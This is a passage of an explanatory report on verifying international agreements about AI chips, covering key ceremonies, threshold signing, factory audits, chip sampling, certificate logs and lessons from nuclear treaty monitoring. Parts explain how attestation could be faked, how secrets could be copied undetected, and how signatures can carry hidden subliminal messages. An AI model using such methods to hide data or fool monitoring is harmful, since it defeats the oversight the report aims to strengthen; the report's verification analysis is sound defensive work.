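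Requiring more shares to use the key makes theft harder but accidental loss of the key more likely. Suppose each share independently has a 5% chance of being lost. Under 3-of-3, losing any share makes the key unusable, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Under 2-of-3, the key becomes unusable only if at least two shares are lost, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. The table also shows the chance that a thief collects enough shares, if each share has a 5% chance of being stolen.

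| Shares needed | Key becomes unusable | Thief can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |

Going from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 improves both figures but requires two more reliable people. The calculation is too optimistic because losses aren't always independent. The pandemic kept all of IANA's officers at home at once, and a war could do the same to the representatives of one country. IANA's annual check helps against ordinary carelessness, since IANA can replace a missing share while enough others remain. Its working HSMs also contain the master key, so losing the shares would not by itself stop a ceremony.

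### The cryptographers who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society in the field, had to throw out its 2025 election because one trustee, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his part of the decryption key. The association's voting system, Helios, encrypts the ballots, and a 3-of-3 rule meant that all three trustees had to supply their parts of the key to decrypt the result. According to the association's statement, quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, this was meant to ensure that no two trustees could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes.

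Heise online's *WTF* confirms that the association started a new election at once. NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election* reports that Yung resigned, Michel Abdalla replaced him, and two of the three key parts will now be enough to decrypt the results. That is probably the right decision for a learned society, though any two trustees can now collude to decrypt votes without the third, which the old rule was supposed to prevent.

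Each voter lost a few minutes because of the accident. If the same thing happened to a firmware signing key whose hash was in the fuses of 10,000 chips, the owners could never install another update unless the chips also held the hash of a spare key. Most groups of officials are also more likely to have this kind of accident than three experts who design such systems for a living.

### Signing without assembling the key

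Secret sharing alone does not protect a key during use, because the holders must combine their shares in a machine that then has the whole key and may keep it. IANA's three cards avoid this in daily use only because the HSM already contains the complete key and the cards merely activate it. Anyone who defeated the HSM would not need the cards.

Threshold signing removes the moment of assembly. Each holder uses their own share to compute a partial signature, and the partial signatures combine into an ordinary one. RSA shows the idea most simply. An RSA signature on a message m is m raised to the power of the private key d, keeping only the remainder after division by a public number N. If d = d₁ + d₂ + d₃, then

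> m^d₁ × m^d₂ × m^d₃ = m^d

so three people can each compute one factor at home and multiply the results. Nobody sends a share anywhere. More elaborate versions work with any k of n holders. The chip can't tell that several people made the signature, so its read-only code needs no change. Elliptic-curve signatures require several rounds of messages between the holders, and the methods for ML-DSA are newer and less tested.

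A state could keep its share in its own HSM on its own territory. This matters because both of IANA's sites are in the United States, whose government could in principle seize the HSMs regardless of the officers' nationalities. The Register reported that IANA had begun considering whether a site abroad would help or only add risk.

A simpler way to share control is for the chip to require several complete signatures. Caliptra can already require one from the vendor and one from the owner, and two rival blocs could each take one of those roles. Each bloc could then generate and guard its key however it liked, without a joint cryptographic computation, but the designers must set the number of signers before the chip is made.

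### Quorums for rival blocs

IANA's policy requires officers to be independent but sets no quotas by country. Requiring only a minimum number of holders, regardless of who they are, works for the DNS because the officers have little reason to form sides, but it works badly when holders have reason to.

Suppose any four of seven people can sign firmware for AI chips, and four of them come from bloc A and three from bloc B. Bloc A can then sign whatever it likes without bloc B's consent. Giving each bloc three key holders and keeping the threshold at four helps less than it seems to, because bloc A needs only one person from bloc B to change sides, and a state has many ways to bribe or threaten one person.

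The parties can instead require a quorum from each bloc. They split the key into two parts that add up to the whole, and each bloc splits its part into shares for its own people. The last column below again assumes a 5% chance of losing each share.

| Rule | Who can sign | Who can block | Key becomes unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 4 of 7 (four from A, three from B) | A alone | A alone | 0.02% |
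| Any 4 of 6 (three from each) | Either bloc with one defector | Either bloc | 0.22% |
| 2 of 3 from each bloc | Only both blocs together | Any two holders from the same bloc | 1.4% |
| 3 of 5 from each bloc | Only both blocs together | Any three holders from the same bloc | 0.23% |

Neither bloc can now sign secretly, but either can veto a signature. The veto is most valuable to a bloc that has found a security hole in its rival's chips, because it gains by refusing to sign the fix. The incentive to refuse is weaker if both blocs run the same firmware, because the bloc that refuses leaves its own chips exposed too. An agreement could also set a deadline for explaining a refusal, though no rule can force a sovereign state to use its share of the key.

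The holders in a bloc quorum also need to understand what they are signing. If bloc B's three holders approve any hash that bloc A reads out to them, their signatures provide no independent check. They should receive the source code in advance, compile it themselves, and compare the resulting hash with the one they are asked to approve.

### Random numbers that nobody chose

Two parties who distrust each other sometimes need a random number that neither chose, for example to decide which devices to inspect. They can produce one with commitments, which bind each party to a number before the other sees it.

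1. Each party privately picks a random 256-bit number and publishes its hash.
2. When both hashes are public, each party reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
3. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ.

The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers was. Without the hashes, whoever revealed second could choose a number to get any result they wanted. A party can still see the likely result first and refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes that result. Everyone would notice the refusal, so the agreement should treat it as a violation rather than allow another draw.

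This result is public, which makes it useless as a private key. For an elliptic-curve key the parties can use the same trick on the public halves. One party picks a secret number a and the other a secret number b. Multiplying each by G, a fixed point on the curve, gives the public values aG and bG. The parties publish hashes of these values, then reveal them, and add them:

> joint public key = aG + bG = (a + b)G

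The matching private key is a + b, and no person or machine ever has it. The commitments are essential here too, because a party that saw aG before choosing its own value could subtract aG from a public key it already controlled and publish the result. The sum would then be the key it controlled. Each party should also prove that it knows the secret number behind its public value. The two can then sign together using a threshold method.

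The procedure also improves on having both parties feed random numbers into one HSM. A backdoored HSM could ignore the inputs and output a key its maker already knew. An observer could detect this only by repeating the calculation, which requires knowing the inputs and therefore the private key. With this procedure, anyone can check the addition of aG and bG without learning a secret.

### What witnesses can't see

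A witness can confirm who was in the room, that the numbers on the sealed bags matched the records, and that the administrator followed the script. With some preparation, a witness can also check the laptop's software against a published hash. These checks make it difficult for one employee to cheat.

A key ceremony does not reveal what happens inside the HSM. The HSM's maker might be able to predict its keys, just as a chip's maker might predict keys from the chip's own random number generator, and the ceremony would still proceed normally. The HSM might also leak the key later through its signatures. An ECDSA signature normally includes a value that depends on a random number, and a maliciously designed device can hide information in that value. IANA relies on HSMs that meet FIPS 140, a US government standard, which may not reassure a rival state.

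Witnesses also can't establish that nobody copied the key before the ceremony. If staff load an existing key into the HSM, the ceremony record covers only how the key was handled that day. Even if the HSM reports that it generated the key during the ceremony, the manufacturer could have installed that key in advance.

Adding witnesses doesn't help if they would all miss the same error. BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* observes that seven cardholders who rely on the same mistaken script "do not create seven independent technical judgments". Each bloc should therefore have its own engineers review the script and the equipment, rather than just sending someone to watch.

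### Checking the device itself

One remedy is to use devices from both sides. In *Part III* of a report on AI chips with built-in mechanisms for verifying agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose passing everything through two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc, and locking the system if their outputs differ. This works for calculations with a single right answer, such as checking a signature, but not for key generation, because two random number generators will produce different outputs even when both are trustworthy. To generate a key, the parties should instead add the outputs together, as in the joint key above, so that one trustworthy device is enough. Comparing signatures from two devices has a different drawback, because both devices need the whole key and a thief could steal it from either one.

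Open designs let each side examine how a device is supposed to work. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra as promising starting points, but warn that a designer can hide a weakness that reviewers won't spot afterwards. Cryptographers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this with Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random number generator. Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another. That would take years, and an open design still doesn't prove that a particular HSM matches it.

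To check the devices themselves, the parties can take apart a random sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in a thousand finished AI devices, which gives a 63% chance of catching at least one bad device if there are 1,000. A ceremony needs only a handful of HSMs, so the parties can examine a far higher proportion. They might buy 20, use a jointly generated random number to choose two for the ceremony, and destructively examine the other 18 in a laboratory. If the maker had altered one device, there would be a 10% chance that it ended up in use. If it had altered three or more, the inspectors would certainly examine at least one of them.

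An inspector can examine an altered device without recognizing it, because a change to a few transistors among millions is easy to miss. If all 20 devices have the same flaw, comparing them won't expose it. The two that go into service are not destroyed, so somebody has to guard them from the day of the draw.

The joint key is the strongest of these options because it leaves each party with less to verify. If each bloc generates its part on a device it trusts, it doesn't matter whether the rival's HSM works as claimed or whether the rival kept a copy of its own part, since that part can't sign anything alone. But the parties have to create the key before the factory writes its hash into the fuses. Chips already in use accept keys that a vendor generated by itself, and no ceremony held now can show who else has a copy of those keys.

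## Checking that the factory did what it claims

Even after a perfect key ceremony, a factory has to write settings and secrets into each chip. An inspector needs to know whether every chip has the right settings and whether anyone copied a secret. The inspector can check the settings by testing finished chips. But copying a secret doesn't change the chip, so evidence about secrecy has to come from the chip's design and how the factory works.

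### Testing every chip

Checking the settings is cheap enough to do on every chip. Inspectors would bring their own equipment and take each chip through five steps:

1. Read its lifecycle state, public fuses and key hashes, and compare them with the agreed values.
2. Search the keys it accepts for known test keys, including those found in other companies' products, as in PKfail.
3. Try to start firmware that it should refuse, such as an altered image, an image signed with a test key, and a genuine image whose version is too old.
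4. Send it a nonce and check that the signed answer matches its certificate.
5. Compare its public key with those of all the other chips.

If this took five minutes per chip, ten test stations could get through 10,000 chips in three and a half days.

Inspectors need every chip's public key to find duplicates reliably. Suppose two of the 10,000 chips have the same secret. Inspectors who tested a random 1% would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking both, but a computer can compare all 10,000 public keys in less than a second.

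These tests show only that a chip rejects the files the inspectors tried. A dishonest designer could hide an extra accepted key in the read-only code, or build a chip that reports false fuse values. Checking the fuse locks is risky because the inspectors must attempt a forbidden write. If the lock is missing, the write succeeds and changes the chip permanently, so they should try this on only a few chips.

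### Leaving fewer secrets to audit

When a factory machine injects a chip's secrets, inspectors have to account for that machine, its HSM, its backups and everyone who operated it, for as long as it was in use. If the chip generates its own secret, inspectors can concentrate on the random number generator and the code that runs it, both of which engineers can study in the design. An honest owner can get further protection by adding entropy.

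OpenTitan supports both injection and self-generation, so an agreement could forbid injection. But a finished chip doesn't show which method the factory used, so somebody would have to be there during production to see that the factory followed the rule and to check the hash of the provisioning software it loaded onto the chips.

### How the phone industry audits SIM factories

SIM makers have long had to convince phone companies that their factories protect secrets. The factories can apply for accreditation from the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body. The GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023) sets out the process. A UICC is the chip in a SIM card.

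A factory applies for an audit, preferably three months ahead, agrees on a date and pays in advance. The GSMA chooses two auditors from different companies, who visit for several days to read documents, interview staff and test some of the controls. They may also send a trial order to follow how the factory generates and returns the card data. A first certificate usually lasts one year and a renewal two.

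The auditors' checklist is GSMA's *SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines* (2023). Among its demands and recommendations are these:

- Two people take part in the sensitive steps of key management, and staff can demonstrate a key ceremony for the auditors.
- Test keys and live keys are never on the same operational system.
- A key is readable only inside an HSM. Anywhere else, staff encrypt it or split it between custodians.
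- The factory prevents duplicate production, unless a phone company has asked for a duplicate and it does no harm.
- Staff count the cards before personalization, either twice independently or once with a witness, and account for every card at the end.
- Two people watch the destruction of rejected cards.
- For eSIMs, the maker can trace each chip's identifier to the site that generated its data, and gets the GSMA's agreement before moving a signing key to another site.

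The scheme is voluntary, but manufacturers have a strong incentive to take part. In Security Explorations' *gsma esa euicc inquiry*, the GSMA explains that an eSIM manufacturer needs accreditation to obtain a GSMA certificate for its products. An agreement on AI chips could create the same incentive by refusing to recognize certificates from factories that hadn't passed an audit.

GSMA's SAS UP scheme is the best existing model for AI chip factories because its auditors examine how people handle secrets as well as the finished product. The scheme also works across borders. GSMA's *SAS UP Certificate Thales DIS Shanghai Co. Ltd. Shanghai China 0626* (2024) accredited a site in Shanghai until June 2026.

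The audit's weakness is that it relies on the factory wanting to keep its secrets safe. A four-day visit covers about half a percent of a two-year certificate, and the factory knows the date in advance. It could follow the rules that week and copy secrets the rest of the time. GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) Subscription Management (SM)* (2026), a certificate for a site in Madrid that manages eSIM subscriptions, certifies compliance only "during the audit" and excludes liability for breaches.

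Even a scheduled visit may be impossible. For another certificate, GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Monty UK Global Ltd London 0227* (2026), the auditors did the main audit remotely because of travel restrictions and visited only the data centre. Rival states should expect similar restrictions during a crisis, when they would most want to inspect a factory.

### A certified card that lost its key

Kigen, the company whose eSIM key researchers extracted in 2025, had passed these audits. GSMA's *Kigen Case Study* (2026) lists accreditation for production in Europe and India. According to Security Explorations' *eSIM security*, the manufacturer of the underlying chip advertised a high security rating, EAL6+, for the product line.

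Neither certificate prevented the attack through the industry's test profile. Kigen's security bulletin *KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) advises against installing that profile in any production environment. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *eSIM Vulnerability* (2025), Kigen said that an attacker needed physical access to the card and "publicly known keys". The profile was another case of test material in a finished product. The case shows that a site's accreditation is weak evidence that its products are secure. It doesn't show that a site audit failed, because the factory may have followed every rule.

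Site audits can also miss what happens to keys sent between companies. British and American spies collected SIM keys during such transfers. Under the GSMA's 2023 guidelines, transfers should be encrypted, but if a customer insists on an insecure method, the supplier need only object in writing. An agreement on AI chips should forbid insecure transfers outright.

### Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3

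The EAL6+ rating comes from Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. A laboratory tests a product against a published set of security claims, at a level of rigour from EAL1 to EAL7. For smart-card chips, evaluators also visit the design and manufacturing sites to check that outsiders can't steal the design or substitute parts.

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's current standard for HSMs and other cryptographic modules. Laboratories test a model's design, including its random number generator and, at the higher levels, its resistance to tampering. The GSMA's 2023 requirements include an HSM certified to level 3 of the previous version, FIPS 140-2, for the keys that sign eSIM certificates.

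| Regime | What the inspectors examine | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| GSMA accreditation | How a factory handles keys, cards and records during a visit | What the factory does between visits |
| Common Criteria | A product's design and resistance to attack, and often the sites that make it | Whether anyone copied the secret in a particular chip |
| FIPS 140-3 | The design of an HSM model | Which certificates a factory signs with its HSM |

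A factory could pass all three and still have its certified HSM sign 2,000 certificates for chips that don't exist.

### Inspectors who stay in the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose that each major bloc keep someone on site at all times, instead of relying on occasional visits. The factory would also have security cameras, access controls and background checks on staff. Where feasible, the production machines would be locked to the agreed design, and making a different design would require an international representative's approval.

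A different party from the manufacturer would then test every security processor. Each chip would go to a randomly chosen testing facility, and each device would later go to a randomly chosen customer. This would make it harder to carry out the collusion that worries OpenTitan's designers, because a dishonest foundry couldn't steer altered chips to a dishonest testing facility. Tamper-evident packaging would protect shipments between sites. The parties would also pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the whole system.

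In *Part II* of the same series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) add that building the security processor into the AI chip itself makes it harder to divert chips before they have one.

Aarne and Petrie think that even an imperfect version would probably stop production from being the weakest link. That is convincing for altered chips, since an attacker would have to compromise the equipment, the random assignment and a test house, and the chips could still be caught in a final sample. It is less convincing for copied secrets, because someone who steals a file of device secrets doesn't alter any chips, so testing them wouldn't reveal the theft. The staff and cameras around the provisioning equipment do far more to protect secrets than the rest of the list.

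### How many chips to examine

Some examinations destroy the chip, so inspectors can do them only on a random sample. Suppose they pick each chip with probability p, and n chips are bad. Each bad chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

> chance of picking at least one bad chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A footnote by Aarne and Petrie mislabels this expression as the chance of picking none, though they interpret the resulting 63% correctly.

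| Bad chips | Chance of picking one, sampling 1 in 1,000 | Chance of picking one, sampling 3 in 100 | Sampling rate needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

Sampling is effective against mass cheating because every bad chip must escape testing for the cheating to go unnoticed. It is much weaker when the cheater needs only a few bad chips. Aarne and Petrie note that smuggling out a powerful AI model might take just one compromised device, and a sample of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly miss it.

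Sampling chips cannot detect the theft of an endorsing authority's key, because the theft produces no bad chips. Sampling also fails when device secrets have been copied, because inspectors may well pick an affected chip but will find nothing wrong with it.

The formula also holds only if inspectors recognize every bad chip they sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by doing the most expensive examinations on only part of the sample. If inspectors photographed the circuits of one in ten sampled chips, they would check only 1 in 10,000 chips for hidden circuits. If 1,000 chips had such a circuit, the chance of catching at least one would fall from 63% to about 10%.

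The factory must not know in advance which chips will be inspected. The parties can draw the sample with a jointly generated random number, but only after the chips are finished and listed. The inspectors should then seal and remove the chosen chips immediately.

### Photographing the circuits

To image a chip, a laboratory removes its layers one at a time by polishing or etching, photographs each with an electron microscope, and compares the pictures with those of a trusted chip. This destroys the chip, and *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) calls the process expensive and time-consuming.

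Baker and colleagues divide the comparison into two parts. The laboratory has to show that the chip matches the layout its designer supplied, and that this layout implements the claimed design. If both hold, inspectors have good evidence on questions that electronic tests can't settle, such as whether the read-only code contains a hidden key or whether the random number generator is the agreed one. Baker and colleagues also warn that an open-source root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not in control of it, so the laboratory has to trace the connections between the root of trust and the rest of the chip.

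Time is the main obstacle. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimates that a conventional scanning optical microscope would take between several hours and tens of days just to record all the image points of a full chip. Baker and colleagues cite up to 100 layers for modern chips. At one day per layer, a single microscope would need more than three months to image one chip.

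They suggest scanning only certain components, or stripping many copies of a chip to different depths and scanning all the layers at once. With 100 copies and 100 microscopes, the scan would take a day instead of three months, but at $30,000 per chip, it would destroy $3 million worth of chips to get one complete set of pictures. Scanning only a security module that took up 1% of the chip's area would also take about a day of microscope time, and would destroy only one chip.

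*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) concerns malicious substitutions that comparing even good electron-microscope images can miss, though other imaging methods might reveal them. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) cautions that a few clean chips don't prove that a whole batch from an untrusted foundry is clean.

Inspectors are more likely to pick an altered chip if they sample from every wafer than if they sample the batch at random. A foundry prints circuits through masks, which act as stencils, so an altered mask would normally affect every chip on a wafer. Suppose a batch has 200 wafers with 60 chips each, and every chip on one wafer is altered. A random sample of 200 chips has about a 64% chance of including an altered one, while a sample of one chip from each wafer is certain to include one. Sampling by wafer requires a reliable record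 of which wafer each chip came from.

A host party may object, with some reason, that imaging would expose the vendor's trade secrets and could expose any key built into the circuits, such as Caliptra's obfuscation key. The parties would probably have to do the imaging in a shared laboratory from which neither side could remove the pictures.

### Counting chips and certificates

Inspectors can catch fictitious chips by reconciliation, checking that separate counts of the same goods agree. OpenTitan's procedure already produces most of the records needed. The factory logs each chip's identifier with its final test results and sends each finished certificate to a registry.

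Suppose the batch of 200 wafers produces these figures:

| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| Places for chips on the wafers | 12,000 |
| Chips that failed at wafer test | 1,600 |
| Chips that failed at final test, before provisioning | 350 |
| Chips provisioned | 10,050 |
| Certificate requests | 10,090 |
| Certificates issued | 10,090 |
| Provisioned chips destroyed as faulty or as samples | 50 |
| Chips shipped | 10,000 |

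The physical counts agree, because 12,000 − 1,600 − 350 = 10,050, and 50 of those chips never left the factory. But the authority issued 40 more certificates than there were provisioned chips.

The factory says that its network failed one afternoon and the tester repeated some requests. Inspectors can check this because a Caliptra chip sends the same public key every time. They find that 28 of the additional certificates repeat a key already on the list. The other 12 have new public keys, and no chip in the factory's test records has the matching private keys, so the network failure doesn't explain them. The authority should revoke these 12, and the inspectors should find out who had access to the signing equipment that day.

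The 50 destroyed chips also have valid certificates. Unless the authority revokes those as well, anyone with a copy of one of the chips' secrets could impersonate that chip.

Inspectors should match individual identifiers and keys, not just totals, because someone could leave 12 real chips without certificates and insert 12 false certificate requests without changing any total. They should also have each chip answer a challenge before it ships.

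Inspectors also need to see the scrap. If the factory reported 12 good chips as failures and kept them, its records would still add up, but the scrap would be 12 chips short. The count also has to start with the wafers, because under an agreement between states, the supplier may be the one hiding chips. The GSMA lets a SIM factory start from its supplier's figure for the number of good chip modules on each reel, which is reasonable between businesses.

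### A public log of certificates

Reconciliation works only if inspectors see every certificate, and a dishonest authority could omit some from its records. Website certificates once had the same weakness. Certificate authorities now submit them to public append-only logs, where nobody can change old entries unnoticed, and major browsers reject certificates that aren't in a log.

The log's operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. Changing or deleting any entry would change this final hash. An inspector who kept last month's final hash can verify that this month's log still contains all of last month's entries. Proving that one certificate is among 10,000 takes only about 14 hashes. The operator could still show different logs to different parties, so the parties should compare their final hashes.

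For AI chips, the vendor would log each certificate before shipping the chip, and checkers would reject any certificate that wasn't in the log. Someone who stole the endorsing authority's key could still sign 2,000 false certificates, but they would have to add them to the log to use them. The log would then contain 2,000 more certificates than the factory had made chips. Logging wouldn't expose a copied device key, because its certificate is genuine and already in the log.

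OpenTitan's registry could supply the entries, but its provisioning appliance has to store messages when the network is down, so certificates could exist for some time before anyone outside the factory knew about them. Requiring each chip's certificate to be in the log before the chip ships would deal with delays caused by outages and make deliberate delays easier to spot.

Vendors may dislike a log that lets competitors see how many chips they make. Vendors could let only the parties to the agreement read the log, or log only a hash of each certificate to hide serial numbers. Inspectors would still need to see the number of entries to compare it with the number of chips.

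## What treaty parties would need before trusting attestation

Audits, counts and public logs make cheating harder, but each state still has to decide whether to rely on the signed reports. American scientists worked on the same problem in the early 1970s, when they designed equipment to verify a proposed ban on nuclear tests.

### Simmons's seismic sensors

Gustavus Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, on a plan to put seismic sensors in boreholes on Soviet territory and send their readings to the United States. According to his paper *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, the two governments had conflicting requirements. The United States had to know that nobody had altered the readings. The Soviet Union had to be able to read every transmission to check that it contained only information the treaty allowed,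 so encrypting the readings would have satisfied only the United States.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues used a single secret key, because nobody had yet published a way to sign with a private key and check with a public one. In their design, the sensor used this key to add a message authentication code to the readable data. The Americans would hand over the key afterwards so that the Soviets could recalculate the code and confirm that it hid nothing. With a new key for each block of data, the delay could be as short as a signal's round trip by satellite, but until each key arrived the Soviets had to trust the Americans not to have hidden anything in the code.

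Public-key signatures removed the delay. The Americans could give the Soviets the public key and put the private key in the sensor, which would erase the key if anyone tampered with the sensor. The Soviets could hold each message back until they had checked it.

But the Americans had created the private key, so they could forge readings. This wouldn't matter if they only wanted to decide whether to leave the treaty, because they would know they had forged nothing. If they wanted to convince the United Nations of a violation, though, the Soviets could dismiss an incriminating reading as a forgery. An inspecting party with a copy of an AI chip's device key would have the same problem.

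### A signature from each party

The designers considered combining secret contributions from all the parties into one key. They dropped the idea because they doubted the equipment, not the mathematics, and decided instead to connect several signing devices in series. The host, the monitor and at least one outside arbiter would each build a device with its own private key, and everyone would have all the public keys. A reading would count as genuine only if every signature was valid.

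Neither government could then forge a reading alone. A host that published its own private key to discredit a recording would gain nothing, because the other signatures would still be valid. The parties would not have to use the same algorithm. According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, each participant in such a system "need only trust the part of the whole which he contributed".

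This is a good principle for AI chips too, and one way to apply it is to require firmware signatures from both blocs. But the scheme protects only the data that comes out of the measuring equipment, and it assumes the equipment works. Unlike a seismometer, which measures the ground, an AI chip measures its own firmware, so if a dishonest chip reports a false measurement, three honest devices will sign it.

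### Messages hidden in signatures

The host also has to worry about what a signature might carry. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed that a signer can hide a message in a signature that passes every check. In the ElGamal method, for example, the signer picks a random number r and calculates a signature with two parts, x and y, so that

> m = ux + ry

Here m is the signed message and u is the private key. (The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large number.) Everyone can see m, x and y, but someone who also knows u can work out r:

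> r = (m − ux) / y

A dishonest signer can use a secret message in place of the random number used to make a signature, and an accomplice with a copy of the private key can read it. The signature looks normal to everyone else.

Simmons had first noticed the danger in a plan to verify the number of American missiles, according to ScienceBlogs (2018). The United States would have moved 100 missiles among 1,000 launch sites, and a Soviet-made cryptographic module at each site would have helped report whether a missile was there. Simmons realized that the modules could also reveal which sites had the missiles, since ten hidden bits would be enough to tell 1,000 sites apart. He wrote this account 20 years later, and a reader has questioned its description of the treaty, but the mathematics doesn't depend on whether that description is accurate.

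The ECDSA signatures in many attestation reports could carry hidden data, up to 48 bytes each with the P-384 curve. If 10,000 chips sent one report a week, a vendor working for the inspecting party could smuggle out 480,000 bytes a week, or more than 200 pages of text. The host could prevent this by keeping the checking equipment in its building and letting only the results leave. The inspecting party would then need to help guard the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar limit for tests on secret AI models, which could return a simple pass or fail. Pass-or-fail results for 10,000 chips would take 1,250 bytes.

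### How nuclear inspectors manage keys today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its organization already runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network manages its keys:

1. Each station generates its key pair inside a security token, a small device that keeps the private key.
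2. The station's public key goes to a certificate authority through the organization's secure portal.
3. The station signs its data. The international data centre and the member states' own centres download its certificate and check the signatures.
4. Revocation lists record when each certificate was valid. The international centre doesn't use data with a failed signature to detect explosions.

Commands to the stations also need signatures, and a switch reports when someone opens the locked equipment. According to *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, a station can't be certified without data authentication. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key methods for treaties with many members. With a shared secret key, every state able to check the data could also forge it.

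As well as relying on keys, the network's analysts compare each station's signals with those from other stations. An underground explosion shakes the ground at many stations, so a false recording from one would probably stand out. AI chips have no equivalent check, because a chip in one data centre can't sense what a chip in another is doing. Power meters, network taps and inspectors would have to provide the comparison.

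Central institutions can still be a weak point. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the international data centre as a potential single point of failure. The endorsing authority for AI chips would pose the same risk.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses cameras that sign their images and electronic seals that record each opening. The agency controls this equipment, a great advantage over verifying AI chips, which the host buys and operates. Even so, a signing key is no safer than the enclosure that holds it, and Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argued in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that seals and standard encryption don't protect monitoring data well enough, especially against electronic and physical attacks.

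Warhead inspections are closer to the AI case because the inspected object is itself secret. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron distinguish the host's need to protect sensitive information from the monitor's need to confirm the measurement. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe the Red Box, a device designed to meet both needs. It checks that data came from authentic equipment, signs the data, and sends it to the host for review before the monitor receives it.

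### Four positions on AI chips

Researchers disagree about how much of this assurance could come from the AI chip itself.

Baker and colleagues treat security features in the chip as one of six layers of evidence. The others are network taps, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so an inspecting party would still have other evidence if a chip feature were broken. The chip offers the most detailed view of code and data, but it may come from suppliers that the inspecting party doesn't trust. One remedy is to replace insecure chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each. Their other remedy is to revoke an untrusted designer's signing key, but this wouldn't work on chips with a single fused hash and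 no spare.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a separate security processor to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design. The processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the private key that signs its reports. The tamper response works independently of the security processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

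If the blocs couldn't agree on an enclosure, each could make its own, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie are optimistic about overseen production but don't expect it to be enough alone, because an early enclosure might not withstand a determined owner. Inspectors would therefore keep a registry of devices and visit a random sample. Devices could also log when they were off, and their owners would have to explain those periods.

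Ansari, who favours tamper evidence over tamper-proofing, thinks a state's laboratory could probe or edit individual chips but not thousands of them. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging a more serious threat, since it could spread to an entire production run. This weakens the case for relying on tamper evidence, because a chip that left the factory with a backdoor would still have an intact seal.

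Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasize that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Remote location checks would be less intrusive, but a state that extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They think engineers could design and test one version of a protective enclosure in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

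Ansari estimates that the most demanding mechanisms would take six to eight years or more, allowing 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough new chips to come into use. Retrofitting, if it works, would avoid much of that second wait, so the two estimates are easier to reconcile than they look.

| Proposal | If the vendor answers to a rival state | Which chips it suits | How much depends on one key |
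|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Verify the design and take away the vendor's signing authority | Outside devices for existing chips; new chips for strong built-in checks | Little, if the other layers work |
| Aarne and Petrie | Agree on a joint design and oversee production | Mostly new chips, plus some recalled ones | A device's reports depend on the key in its enclosure |
| Ansari | Look for backdoors and signs of tampering | Mostly new chips | Less where inspections and registries support the reports |
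| Scher and Thiergart | Rely on inspectors' own access | Existing chips at first | Nothing for physical counts, a lot for remote checks |

For an agreement that had to start within a year or two, Scher and Thiergart's approach is the most realistic because it doesn't depend on who made the chips. Aarne and Petrie offer more for chips not yet designed. Either way, the parties would be wise to keep several of Baker and colleagues' layers in case the hardware is weaker than they thought.

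### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

China and the United States are a long way from designing chips together. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to have location tracking, and said American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence with the summons.

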